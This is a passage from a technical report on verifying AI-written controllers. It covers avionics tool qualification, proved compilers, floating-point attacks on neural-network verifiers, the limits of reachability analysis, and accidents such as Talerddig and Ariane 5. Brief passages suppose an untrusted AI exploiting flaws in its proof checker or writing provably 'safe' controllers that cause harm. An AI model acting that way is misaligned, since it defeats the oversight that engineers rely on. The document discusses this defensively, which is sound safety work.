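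No such margin protects against a compiler that produces wrong instructions or a processor that executes correct ones wrongly. Ammann lists verifying code against models of the hardware as a later aim of ARIA's programme. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers must also show that any code not derived from the requirements is harmless. For example, a mathematics library installed for its trigonometric functions brings in many other functions that the requirements don't call for.

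### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts programs by the worst failure they could contribute to. Its companion DO-330 covers the tools that developers use. *Qualifying* a tool means producing evidence that it can be trusted for its task in a particular project. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool must be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. Most projects don't qualify their compiler, because they test the compiled program anyway.

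The level of qualification depends on the harm an error could cause and on what the tool could do wrong. EASA's guidance gives these levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| Software level and worst failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result replaces other checks | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
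| B, hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C, major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D, minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator could insert an error into the code it produces. FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) justifies less strict requirements for testing tools by pointing out that they let an error into the aircraft only if some other process has already made it. A tool at TQL-1 must meet 76 objectives, while a tool at TQL-5 must meet only 14, none of which requires evidence of how its makers developed it.

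### SCADE's qualified generator

SCADE is Ansys's commercial toolset for control software. Engineers draw block diagrams and state machines, and a generator called KCG turns them into C or Ada code. *Scade 6*, by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, describes the language behind the diagrams. Every variable is a stream with one value per cycle, and a program defines each value from current and earlier ones. A filter that averages the current and previous readings takes one line.

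The language is deliberately restrictive. KCG refuses to generate code unless the program passes four analyses:

- Every operation receives data of the right type, and no array access falls outside the array.
- Values that the program combines are available in the same cycle.
- No value depends on itself within a cycle.
- No output depends on a value from before the first cycle.

The averaging filter, for instance, has no previous reading when it starts, so the engineer must specify its first output. A program that passes runs in bounded memory and always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. But the language treats each cycle's computation as instantaneous, so engineers must check afterwards that the real program is fast enough.

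Ansys qualified KCG at TQL-1 with documents and tests, not with a proof. The developers formally specified the language's rules and every transformation. The static rules alone fill about a hundred pages, and the detailed design more than a thousand. One team wrote the roughly 50,000-line generator from this specification, and an independent team used the specification to test it. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, estimates that qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software. The effort is worthwhile because the generator can be reused. Colaço and colleagues count about a hundred level A avionics systems developed with KCG. Thales also developed a qualified generator, at TQL-2 for level B software (Aviation Today, 2017).

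In return, developers may skip most reviews of the generated source code. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* explains that they need not check whether the code matches the model, follows the planned architecture or can be traced back to the design. They lose this exemption if they edit the code by hand, which Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C* says is not allowed.

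People still review the requirements and check that the model meets them. They also examine any hand-written components, check for overflow, determine the longest running time and test the compiled program on the target computer. For the most critical software, they trace the machine code back to the source. Pothon stresses that a code generator must not be used to verify the model. If an engineer sets the braking value b too high, the generator reproduces the mistake in the code. Ansys, which sells SCADE, estimates that it halves the cost of level A software.

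An AI could write a SCADE model instead of C code. SCADE's restrictions would exclude many programming errors, and developers have to review and test the model whoever wrote it. The language has matrix operations, so the model could contain a small neural network. But nobody can judge a network by reading its weights, so a machine-checked proof would have to replace much of the review.

### Proving the translator or checking each translation

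Developers can go beyond tests and prove that the translator is correct. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it in the proof assistant Coq and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in every compiler. The errors in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. The researchers found no wrong code from the verified parts, even after about six years of processor time.

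Vélus extends this guarantee to a core of Lustre, the language SCADE is based on. It translates the program and passes the result to CompCert. Whenever compilation succeeds, the assembly code is provably equivalent to the original program. Colaço and colleagues wanted a similar proof for KCG. They noted that an earlier hand-written proof covered only the core language, and that fitting formal proofs into industrial certification is not only a scientific problem.

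*Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced in 1998, checks each run of the compiler instead of proving the compiler itself correct. After each run, a separate program tries to prove that the output matches the input. Suppose the source code computes v²/(2b) and the compiled code divides v² by b + b. The validator has to show that b + b always equals 2b, which is easy. If the compiled code instead multiplies v by v/(2b), the results agree for real numbers but may differ after rounding. A validator that models rounding therefore rejects it, which causes delay but no harm.

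Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein applied this method in 2013 to seL4, a small operating system kernel with a proof of its C code. They used SMT solvers for nearly all of the proof that an ordinary compiler's output matched 9,500 lines of C. According to Ammann, verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

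Avionics developers can use a less formal version of the same idea. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) describes a project that generates the code twice, with two independently developed generators, and compares the results. Alternatively, a second tool can reconstruct the model from the code. Even at level A, the checking tools may then need only TQL-5, and the generator that produces the code needs no qualification. Pothon presents this as his own view because a working group of experts could not agree on the topic.

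Developers cannot use the cheaper qualification to reduce their testing, and they must check running time, memory use and floating-point arithmetic separately. They must also show that the two tools share no code that could cause the same error in both. Pothon says the approach has worked for generators of fixed data such as databases, whose correct content can be defined exactly. A lookup table like the one in ACAS X is data of this kind. Source code generated from a design model also needs manual review.

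Researchers have used both methods to connect a proof about a physical plant to machine code. In 2018, Brandon Bohrer and colleagues, including Mitsch and Platzer, presented VeriPhy. It starts from a proof in the same logic as the braking proofs, replaces real numbers with machine numbers that bound them from both sides, and uses a verified compiler to produce a program that includes a runtime monitor.

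### Why a language model's output needs checking

According to Pothon, developers who want to qualify a code generator must write down every rule it uses to translate its input, verify those rules and test that the tool follows them. Nobody can write such rules for a language model. The rules also make testing informative, because a conventional generator handles every instance of a construct the same way, so a representative set of inputs can stand for all the others. With a language model, a small change in the wording of a request may produce a different program.

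Lack of repeatability is a weaker objection. The FAA's order, which interprets the predecessor of DO-178C and has since been replaced, says that only deterministic tools may qualify. A developer could make a language model always produce the same program for the same request by freezing its weights, switching off random sampling and fixing the hardware, but this would give no assurance about the program it produced for a different request.

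Engineers at ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, reach a similar conclusion. Their *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) describes the output of AI tools as probabilistic and a poor fit for qualification, and says that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes. Requiring a human goes further than necessary, because DO-330's supporting material allows a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one, as long as the checks together cover every objective. In a 2026 paper on aviation AI, EASA says that AI tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

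A more permissive view is that some AI tools could themselves qualify. EASA's paper does not rule this out, since it calls for qualification in proportion to the risk when people rely on an AI tool's unverified output. A draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). The most plausible candidate is an AI that reviews code, because a tool that can miss errors but not introduce them faces the lowest requirements. Its users would still have to show what it reliably detects.

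For an AI that writes controllers, checking the output is the practical choice. The proof checker then needs qualification at TQL-5, or at TQL-4 if the proof replaces other checks on level A or B software. A proof of safety meets only some of the objectives, so developers must still check the rest, such as whether all the code traces to a requirement.

Checking tools get lighter qualification because two separate processes must fail before an error gets through. This reasoning assumes that the failures are independent, which they no longer are if an untrusted AI searches for programs that exploit a flaw in the checker. A checker for AI-written code may therefore deserve stricter qualification than the table requires.

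### Verified networks that fail in floating point

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used image classifiers to show how someone can exploit such a flaw. A verifier had certified that no small change to certain images would alter the network's answer, but it had not modelled rounding accurately. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could only just certify them, then found changes within the certified limits that made the running network misclassify them. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give false results.

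In 32-bit floating point, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. A network that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 therefore outputs 0. If the processor subtracts first, it gets 1. A proof in exact arithmetic would guarantee an output of 1 in either order.

Ordinary controllers seldom contain such extreme numbers, and a margin like the one in the LLM2Cert example would cover normal rounding error. The danger is greater when an optimiser pushes a controller to the edge of what the verifier accepts, or when the controller's author wants it to fail.

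Some verifiers round every bound outwards so that their own rounding errors cannot produce a false proof. The proof then holds for the network in exact arithmetic, but may not hold for the network as it runs on its processor. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity built networks that behave differently depending on the precision and order of the calculations, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to them. To be sound for the running network, a proof must therefore either bound the rounding error for every order of operations the hardware may use or model one fixed order exactly. Both are easier for a small controller on a simple processor than for a large network on a graphics card.

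### Aviation standards in 2026

Regulators are still writing the rules for machine learning on board aircraft. AIN (2024) describes the second issue of EASA's concept paper, which covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them and takes decisions under their oversight (level 2). EASA has since put forward its first regulatory proposal on AI and plans a second for 2026. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the first proposal covers systems that learn from data with or without labelled examples. It leaves for later both reinforcement learning, the method behind the learned controllers for tokamaks and racing drones, and generative AI, which includes language models.

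The industry's own standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment. According to ELISA's workshop slides from June 2026, publication was planned for the end of that year.

These documents mainly concern AI that is part of the product. If an AI writes a short program of readable rules, the aircraft contains no machine learning, and developers can submit the program under DO-178C like any other software. They would have to verify it without relying on the AI that wrote it, but need not wait for a standard that covers language models.

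## Which control tasks can be settled in advance

Only some tasks allow a verified controller, however good the tools for producing and checking code become. The proofs about the vehicle, the server room and the aircraft all rely on the same five features of the task, and nobody can settle a task before deployment if it lacks any of them.

### Five conditions

- *A model with bounded uncertainty.* A proof covers everything the model allows, so somebody must be able to state limits on what the plant and its surroundings can do. For the server room, the limit was a heating rate of at most 0.5 °C per minute.
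- *A measurable state.* The controller acts only on what its sensors report, so they must supply every quantity in the invariant with a known maximum error.
- *A specification over that state.* A formula must be able to separate the unsafe states from the rest, as s < 0 does for the vehicle.
- *A safe action in every permitted state.* An invariant survives a cycle only if at least one available action preserves it.
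- *Change slower than re-verification.* Each proof has to remain valid for longer than it takes to produce the next one.

The last condition depends on how fast the plant changes compared with the margin in the proof. Suppose the server room now warms by at most 0.4 °C per minute, and this maximum rises by 0.01 °C per minute each month as the operators add computers. A proof that assumes a maximum of 0.5 °C per minute remains valid for ten months, and redoing it takes minutes. But a tyre's grip can halve within a second on a patch of ice, which leaves no time for a new proof. The model has to include the ice from the start, and the vehicle has to drive more cautiously.

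### ARIA's criteria and the advocates' exclusions

In his thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple listed seven criteria for an early demonstration, and two of them overlap with these conditions. A problem should be "known in principle", meaning that it is hard ideally only because it has many moving parts, and not mainly because scientific consensus or detailed measurements are lacking. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in the starting state don't lead to very different outcomes. Control requires less predictability than this, because a controller measures the state again in every cycle. The criterion makes more sense for forecasting, which the programme also meant to cover. Even so, the thesis names weather prediction, the textbook case of such sensitivity, as a possible application.

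The other criteria concern whether a demonstration would be worthwhile and convincing. The problem should come in sizes from almost trivial to far beyond current methods, and there should be an existing controller to compare against. The task should be one where a lack of trust is holding back automation. The data should be free of systematic bias, and success should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

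None of the seven requires a clear specification, a safe action or slow change, although the thesis includes plans for a backup controller and tools for writing specifications. Perhaps for this reason, its candidates include medical devices and robots in human environments, which are much harder to settle in advance than a cooling plant. Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists both.

The five conditions rule out the tasks that Ammann excludes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Chatbots lack a specification, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and tasks that depend on individual people's choices lack a useful bound on behaviour.

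Ammann also intends the approach only for AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable AI could write a controller that has a valid proof but still causes harm through a physical effect unknown to the people who audited the model.

### Limits that faster computers do not remove

An automatic verifier can still fail on a task that meets all five conditions. Many plants switch between modes that follow different physical laws, and engineers model them as *hybrid automata*. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second with it in the other. The basic safety question, called *reachability*, is whether the system can ever enter a given set of states, such as those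 in which the tank overflows.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is *undecidable* for hybrid automata in general, which means that no algorithm can correctly decide it for all of them. Adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to a system of ordinary clocks is enough to make reachability undecidable. The variables of such a system can imitate a computer program's memory, so an algorithm that decided reachability could also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

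They also identified a class of systems for which an algorithm always finds the answer. Each variable in these systems changes at a rate within set limits, and it must be reset to a new value whenever those limits change. The real tank doesn't qualify, because its water level doesn't jump when the valve turns.

Mitra concludes in *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety is impossible for the wider class. No verifier can therefore settle every system in that class, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular tank is safe. An AI designing a controller also has an advantage over someone who must analyse an existing one, because it can discard any design the verifier cannot settle and try a simpler one.

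Computing a controller directly from its requirements can also take an enormous amount of computation. Engineers often write requirements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One requirement might be that whenever a lorry arrives, a forklift eventually unloads it. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that computing a controller from full LTL takes doubly exponential time. If a formula of length n needed exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, a length of 5 would take about 4 billion steps and a length of 6 about 18 billion billion.

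Bloem and colleagues therefore restrict the requirements to a form called GR(1), which requires that if each of m assumptions about the environment keeps coming true, each of n guarantees must too. The number of steps then grows at most in proportion to mnN², where N is the number of states, and each step handles a whole set of states at once. But N doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so twenty variables give about a million states and forty give about a trillion.

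GR(1) synthesis generated a controller for an industrial computer bus, and *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) applied it to a toy robot. But a GR(1) controller can also satisfy its specification by making an assumption about its environment fail. If the forklift has to keep unloading only as long as people keep clearing the aisle, it could park where it blocks them and then stop unloading.

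### Growth with the number of variables

For plants with continuous variables, a standard method is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game in which the controller acts to keep the plant out of the unsafe states while disturbances push it towards them. The solution assigns each state a number whose sign shows whether the controller can keep a plant starting there out of the unsafe states. The solution also provides the set of safe states and a controller that keeps the plant among them.

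A computer usually calculates these numbers on a grid. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per cell, three variables need a million cells (4 MB), five need 10¹⁰ (40 GB) and ten need 10²⁰ (400 million terabytes). Chen and Tomlin (2015) say in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* that problems become intractable at about five variables, the number in the main table of ACAS X.

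*Decomposition* replaces one large grid with several small ones. If ten variables split into two groups of four and one of two, the grids need about 200 million cells in total. Chen and Tomlin's method recovers the exact solution from the parts if the groups evolve independently. Bansal and colleagues describe later methods that let the groups share some variables and controls. These methods have handled quadrotor models with six and ten variables.

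Disturbances that affect several groups make the result less exact. For example, if the wind can reach 10 m/s, separate analyses of the northward and eastward directions each allow for the full 10 m/s, which together amount to a diagonal wind of about 14 m/s. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) shows that the error in the combined result is on the cautious side.

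A neural network can also replace the grid. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains one to satisfy the game's equation at sampled states, so the computation required depends on the complexity of the solution and not directly on the number of variables. But *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) warns that the network's values can be far from the true ones, so it extracts a smaller set of states that is safe with a stated probability.

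*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead proves a maximum error for the network, which gives firm inner and outer limits on the true set. But the maximum must hold over the whole region of interest, and proving that brings back some of the difficulty. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate values on test problems with up to 80 variables, but these tests don't prove a limit on the error.

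Formal certificates for much larger systems rely on the system being *monotone*, which means that raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In a simple traffic model, for example, adding cars now never leads to fewer cars later. If adding cars also never turns an unsafe state into a safe one, a single simulation that starts with the maximum number of cars on every road gives an upper limit for all lighter traffic.

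In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour use monotonicity to train barrier certificates from a simulator, without the plant's equations. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. The method requires engineers to know from the physics that the plant is monotone, and the certificate is only as reliable as the simulator.

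Alavi and colleagues argue that the restriction to monotone systems is mild because any system fits inside a larger monotone one. Such an embedding typically tracks an upper and a lower limit for each variable, and the two can drift so far apart that they can't be used to prove anything. Engineers can also design some controllers to make a plant monotone, as with droop control in power systems. Size alone therefore no longer rules out a plant as large as a regional grid, if it has a suitable structure.

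### Six tasks and what limits them

*Aircraft separation* has well-understood physics and a precise specification, so the weak point is measurement. ACAS X estimates the horizontal distance to an intruder from the straight-line distance and the altitude difference. If the intruder is 1,000 ft higher and 100 ft away horizontally, overestimating the straight-line distance by 20 ft raises the horizontal estimate to 225 ft. In one encounter that Kouskoulas and colleagues examined, the true horizontal distance fell from 600 to 500 ft while the estimate rose from 50 to 800 ft. The developers made the tracking more stable in later versions.

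With many aircraft, the number of variables also makes the proof difficult. Bansal and colleagues describe a scheme that ranks drones in a strict order, and each drone plans around the airspace reserved by those above it. Imposing this rule on the traffic makes the proof manageable.

In *grid balancing*, the state is easy to measure because the grid's frequency falls when supply is short. The grid is harder to model because its response depends on which power stations are running. Suppose a 50 Hz grid suddenly loses 5% of its generation. If its rotating machines store enough energy to supply full output for four seconds, the frequency starts to fall at 0.31 Hz per second and, without any correction, reaches 49 Hz in 3.2 seconds. If wind and solar power have replaced half of those machines, it reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. A proof must cover the lowest stored energy that operators allow.

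*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) trains neural networks to make wind turbines supply extra power after a disturbance. The networks learn from near-optimal responses computed in advance, and constraints based on a Lyapunov function keep the system stable. The test system has 33 nodes, far fewer than a national grid.

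*Building cooling* changes slowly, and full cooling is usually a safe action. The obstacle is the cost of making a physical model of each building, which Luo and colleagues chose to avoid. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) does part of its verification without such a model, by proving properties of the controller alone. The controller is a decision tree in which exactly one path of tests leads to each temperature setting. A program works out which inputs follow each path, checks whether the resulting setting is acceptable for those inputs, and corrects the tree if it isn't.

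This settled two of the paper's three criteria with certainty, while random sampling gave only a probability for the third. A proof that the tree selects more cooling when a room is hot doesn't show that the room will cool down, because showing that also requires a model of the building.

*An insulin pump* may have no safe action available, because it can add insulin but not remove it. Suppose that each unit eventually lowers a patient's blood glucose by at most 50 mg/dL, and that the reading is 170 and must not fall below 70. Ignoring food, the patient can have at most two units of active insulin, including any already delivered. If exercise then raises the effect to 80 mg/dL per unit, those two units would lower the reading to 10, and switching off the pump would not prevent it. A pump that also delivered glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, could counteract the drop.

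In 2017 Xin Chen, Souradeep Dutta and Sriram Sankaranarayanan set out to verify that a simple pump controller keeps blood glucose in a safe range overnight, using a physiological model of up to nine variables. Night is the easiest time to cover because a sleeping patient doesn't eat or exercise.

*City driving* lacks a useful bound on what other people do. In the same year, researchers at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that includes assumptions about other drivers, such as how hard the car in front can brake. When the vehicle from the braking example follows another car and both are travelling at 20 m/s, a gap of 11 m is enough if the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If that car might stop dead, the gap must be 36 m. The rules are meant to prevent collisions if everyone follows them. If someone else breaks them, the vehicle may crash without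 being to blame, so the specification is weaker than "no collisions".

The number of road users is another difficulty. Bansal and Tomlin's collision problem, taken from driving, has nine variables, which is only enough for the positions and headings of three vehicles.

*A household robot* is hard to verify mainly because it lacks a specification of the harms it must avoid. Mitsch and colleagues' proofs cover a robot that drives around people and furniture. A robot that also cooks and cleans must not leave a knife within a child's reach or mix bleach with acid. Specifying these harms requires concepts such as "knife" and "child", which no sensor reports directly, and the specification must also cover new objects that people bring home.

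### Perception

A self-driving car has the same difficulty with pedestrians. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is easy to write as a formula over positions and speeds, but the car's cameras supply pixels. One high-definition colour image consists of about six million numbers, and nobody knows a formula that picks out the images with a pedestrian in them, so engineers train detectors on examples.

A proof about a car's braking starts from the pedestrian detector's output and assumes an error rate for it. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 in 100 images, and the car takes ten images before it has to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all ten would be 1 in 10²⁰. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so whatever hides her in one, such as dark clothing at night, will probably hide her in the rest. The true chance could be close to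 1 in 100, and a proof about braking cannot lower it.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, testers need about three million independent encounters without a miss.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* also describes training a small racing car on more than 16,000 inputs from the car's own viewpoint. This shows that a network can learn from raw sensor data, but it doesn't supply a formula that defines safety in terms of that data.

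Engineers can sometimes replace a recognition problem with a cruder test that a sensor can perform directly. For example, a light curtain around an industrial robot stops the machine when anything interrupts its beams. The specification can be exact because the system doesn't have to recognise a person, although the robot also stops for a dropped glove. This approach is less practical for a car in a city, which would make little progress if it stopped for every object near its path.

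### An AI planner above verified movements

Parts of a control task may be possible to settle in advance even when the whole task is not. For the household robot, a general AI could choose the goals, such as fetching a cup from the kitchen, while a verified controller carried out each movement, so the AI would never command the motors directly.

FaSTrack, a method that Bansal and colleagues describe, connects the two levels. A planner uses a simplified model to find a path quickly, and a safety controller follows the path. Before deployment, a reachability calculation finds the greatest distance the vehicle can stray from the path under any permitted disturbance. The planner then keeps at least that far from every obstacle. A robot 40 cm wide that strays by at most 20 cm needs a gap of 80 cm, so it can use a 90 cm doorway. If it might stray by 30 cm, it needs 100 cm and can't use that doorway.

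Researchers have demonstrated FaSTrack on a quadrotor model with ten variables. FaSTrack works with different planners, so a general AI could do the planning, provided that its paths stay within the speeds and turns assumed in the calculation and its map shows every obstacle.

When one manoeuvre follows another, the proof for the second also has to cover every state in which the first can end. Kouskoulas and colleagues built a library of seven plans for aircraft, each with one or two manoeuvres, and the last manoeuvre in a plan can continue indefinitely.

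This arrangement guarantees that the movements are safe, but the AI can still choose a harmful goal. A robot could carry a pan of hot oil across the kitchen without touching anything and set it down next to a toddler. The AI is also still in the loop, although it might choose a goal only every few minutes, which leaves time for a person or a second AI to review each choice.

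## What happens when conditions leave the verified envelope

Suppose the vehicle from the braking example approaches its obstacle at 20 m/s on an icy road. Its controller assumes that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², so it starts braking when the obstacle is 36.0 m away. The road allows only 3 m/s². The vehicle would need 66.7 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 13.6 m/s (49 km/h), about two seconds after braking begins.

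Once the vehicle leaves the verified envelope, the proof is still valid but no longer implies anything about where the vehicle will stop. Writing down the proof's assumptions helps only if a person or device detects in time that one of them has failed.

### Ways out of the envelope

Drift can be slow, like the wear of brake pads, or sudden, like a patch of ice. It can start in several places:

- *The plant changes.* Brakes wear, a chiller collects dirt, or a repair shop fits a different part.
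- *A disturbance exceeds its limit.* The server room warms by 1.2 °C per minute when the proof allows for 0.5.
- *A sensor gives false readings.* A thermometer sticks at 22 °C while the room heats up.
- *People or other controllers behave differently.* The car in front brakes harder than the model allows.
- *Someone reuses the controller in a new setting.* The same program goes into a heavier vehicle.

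Bloomfield and Rushby believe that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering a system. The official inquiries described here support that view. They concern systems whose safety rested on engineering analysis and testing rather than formal proofs, so they are evidence of how assumptions fail, but not of how often verified controllers fail.

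### A train on slippery rails

A train collision in Wales, in which one passenger died, closely resembles the vehicle on ice. On 21 October 2024 a train was due to wait in a passing loop near Talerddig while another came towards it on a single line. The first train slid through the loop, ran about 1,080 m past its stopping point and hit the oncoming train.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch explains the causes in *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026). An onboard computer applies the brakes if the train exceeds the speed from which it can still slow down for the next restriction. Here it applied them at full strength, but the train slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s² in the passing loop. With good grip, full braking slows this type of train at about 0.88 m/s².

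These trains can drop sand on the rails to restore grip. The automatic sander did not work, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver did not use the emergency sander. According to RAIB's tests, working sanders would have prevented the accident.

The signalling system's safety model assumed that trains brake at a predictable rate whatever the state of the rails. On a typical autumn morning, this type of train needs working sanders to brake at that rate. Because the computer supervises the train continuously, engineers had also accepted shorter safety margins beyond the stopping points. RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies involved recognised how much now depended on the sanders, and lists the mismatch as a possible underlying factor.

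The margins came from braking standards and simple assessments of overrun risk, not from a formal proof. A proof that assumed the same braking rate would have been valid but would not have prevented the collision.

### A blackout of an unfamiliar kind

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than half a minute. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a cascade driven by rising voltage and finds no single cause.

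Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Other generators then disconnected because the voltage was too high, which reduced absorption again and raised the voltage further. Three groups of disconnections removed about 2,010 MW of generation within 20 seconds.

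The grid's automatic defences disconnected customers, which helps when generation is short but does not lower an excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that its defence systems activated as planned but could not contain this kind of incident.

The blackout belongs to two of the classes above. The defences could not handle that kind of disturbance, and other controllers did not behave as the operator needed. Many generators' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid, and some conventional power stations did not absorb reactive power as required.

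The defences were conventional schemes without formal proofs, but a proof could easily have had the same gap. For example, the simple calculation of falling frequency in the previous section leaves out voltage, so a controller proved safe in that model could still have let the grid collapse.

### A rocket with its predecessor's software

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused Ariane 4's unit for measuring orientation and movement, with nearly the same software. One routine stored a value related to horizontal speed as a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

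According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an overflow error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of the three, a value related to horizontal velocity, had stayed within range on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The value overflowed after about 37 seconds, in a routine that served no purpose after lift-off, and the inertial reference unit shut down, as its specification required.

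The accident also involved false sensor data. The main computer treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The engineers had analysed and tested the software but not formally verified it. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit with that trajectory. The board said that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its operating limits, and a verified envelope is one such declaration. A proof that the value fits into 16 bits would have had to assume a limit on horizontal speed, and engineers could have compared that limit with the new trajectory before reusing the unit.

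### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Some evidence about systems that do have proofs comes from software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
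| Unverified layer between the verified code and the network or disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications and related test cases | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, but found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors, so the proofs had been effective.

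Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about what lay just outside the proof. One server crashed when only part of a client's request arrived, because its code relied on a single network read always returning the whole request. Another depended on a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Two of the bugs in the tools could make a verifier accept incorrect programs.

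One layer of a controller reads the sensors and operates the actuators. Suppose that layer in a vehicle reports an obstacle 60 feet away as the number 60, but the verified braking rule uses metres. The rule then allows the vehicle to accelerate as if the obstacle were 60 m away, when it is only 18.3 m away.

These interface components usually contained only a few hundred lines, so thorough testing is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They studied three research prototypes and concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in other components. The bug count is therefore more useful for deciding where to test than for estimating how many errors to expect.

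### Margins in the proof

The simplest defence is to prove the controller safe for worse conditions than anyone expects. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the Spanish cascade.

Margins reduce performance, however, and in some conditions no margin is enough. A train travelling at 95 km/h needs about 400 m to stop if it decelerates at 0.88 m/s², but about 1 km at 0.35 m/s². Beyond the Talerddig loop, the rails were so slippery and the slope so steep that full braking only balanced gravity, and the train would not have stopped there at any distance. According to a 2010 project document quoted by RAIB, allowing for every level of grip would make the signalling too conservative for normal operation, which therefore relied on drivers to adapt when grip was very low.

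Engineers can calculate how much drift a barrier certificate's margin covers. In the LLM2Cert example, the barrier B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on its boundary. One term in the plant's equations, −0.3x₁, acts like a spring of strength 0.3. If that strength changes by c, the rate changes by 2cx₁x₂, which is at most c in size on the boundary. The proof therefore still holds for any strength above 0 and below 0.6.

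But the same margin has to cover every other error. With an update every 0.07 time units, sampling can use 0.28 of the 0.3, which leaves 0.02 for drift. If the controller updates ten times as often, about 0.27 remains.

### Checking the model during operation

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives runtime monitors from the verified model to check whether the plant still behaves as the proof assumes. In the paper's example, a controller sets the net flow f into a water tank with maximum level m and acts again within ε seconds. If the current level is x, the proof requires f to be at most (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

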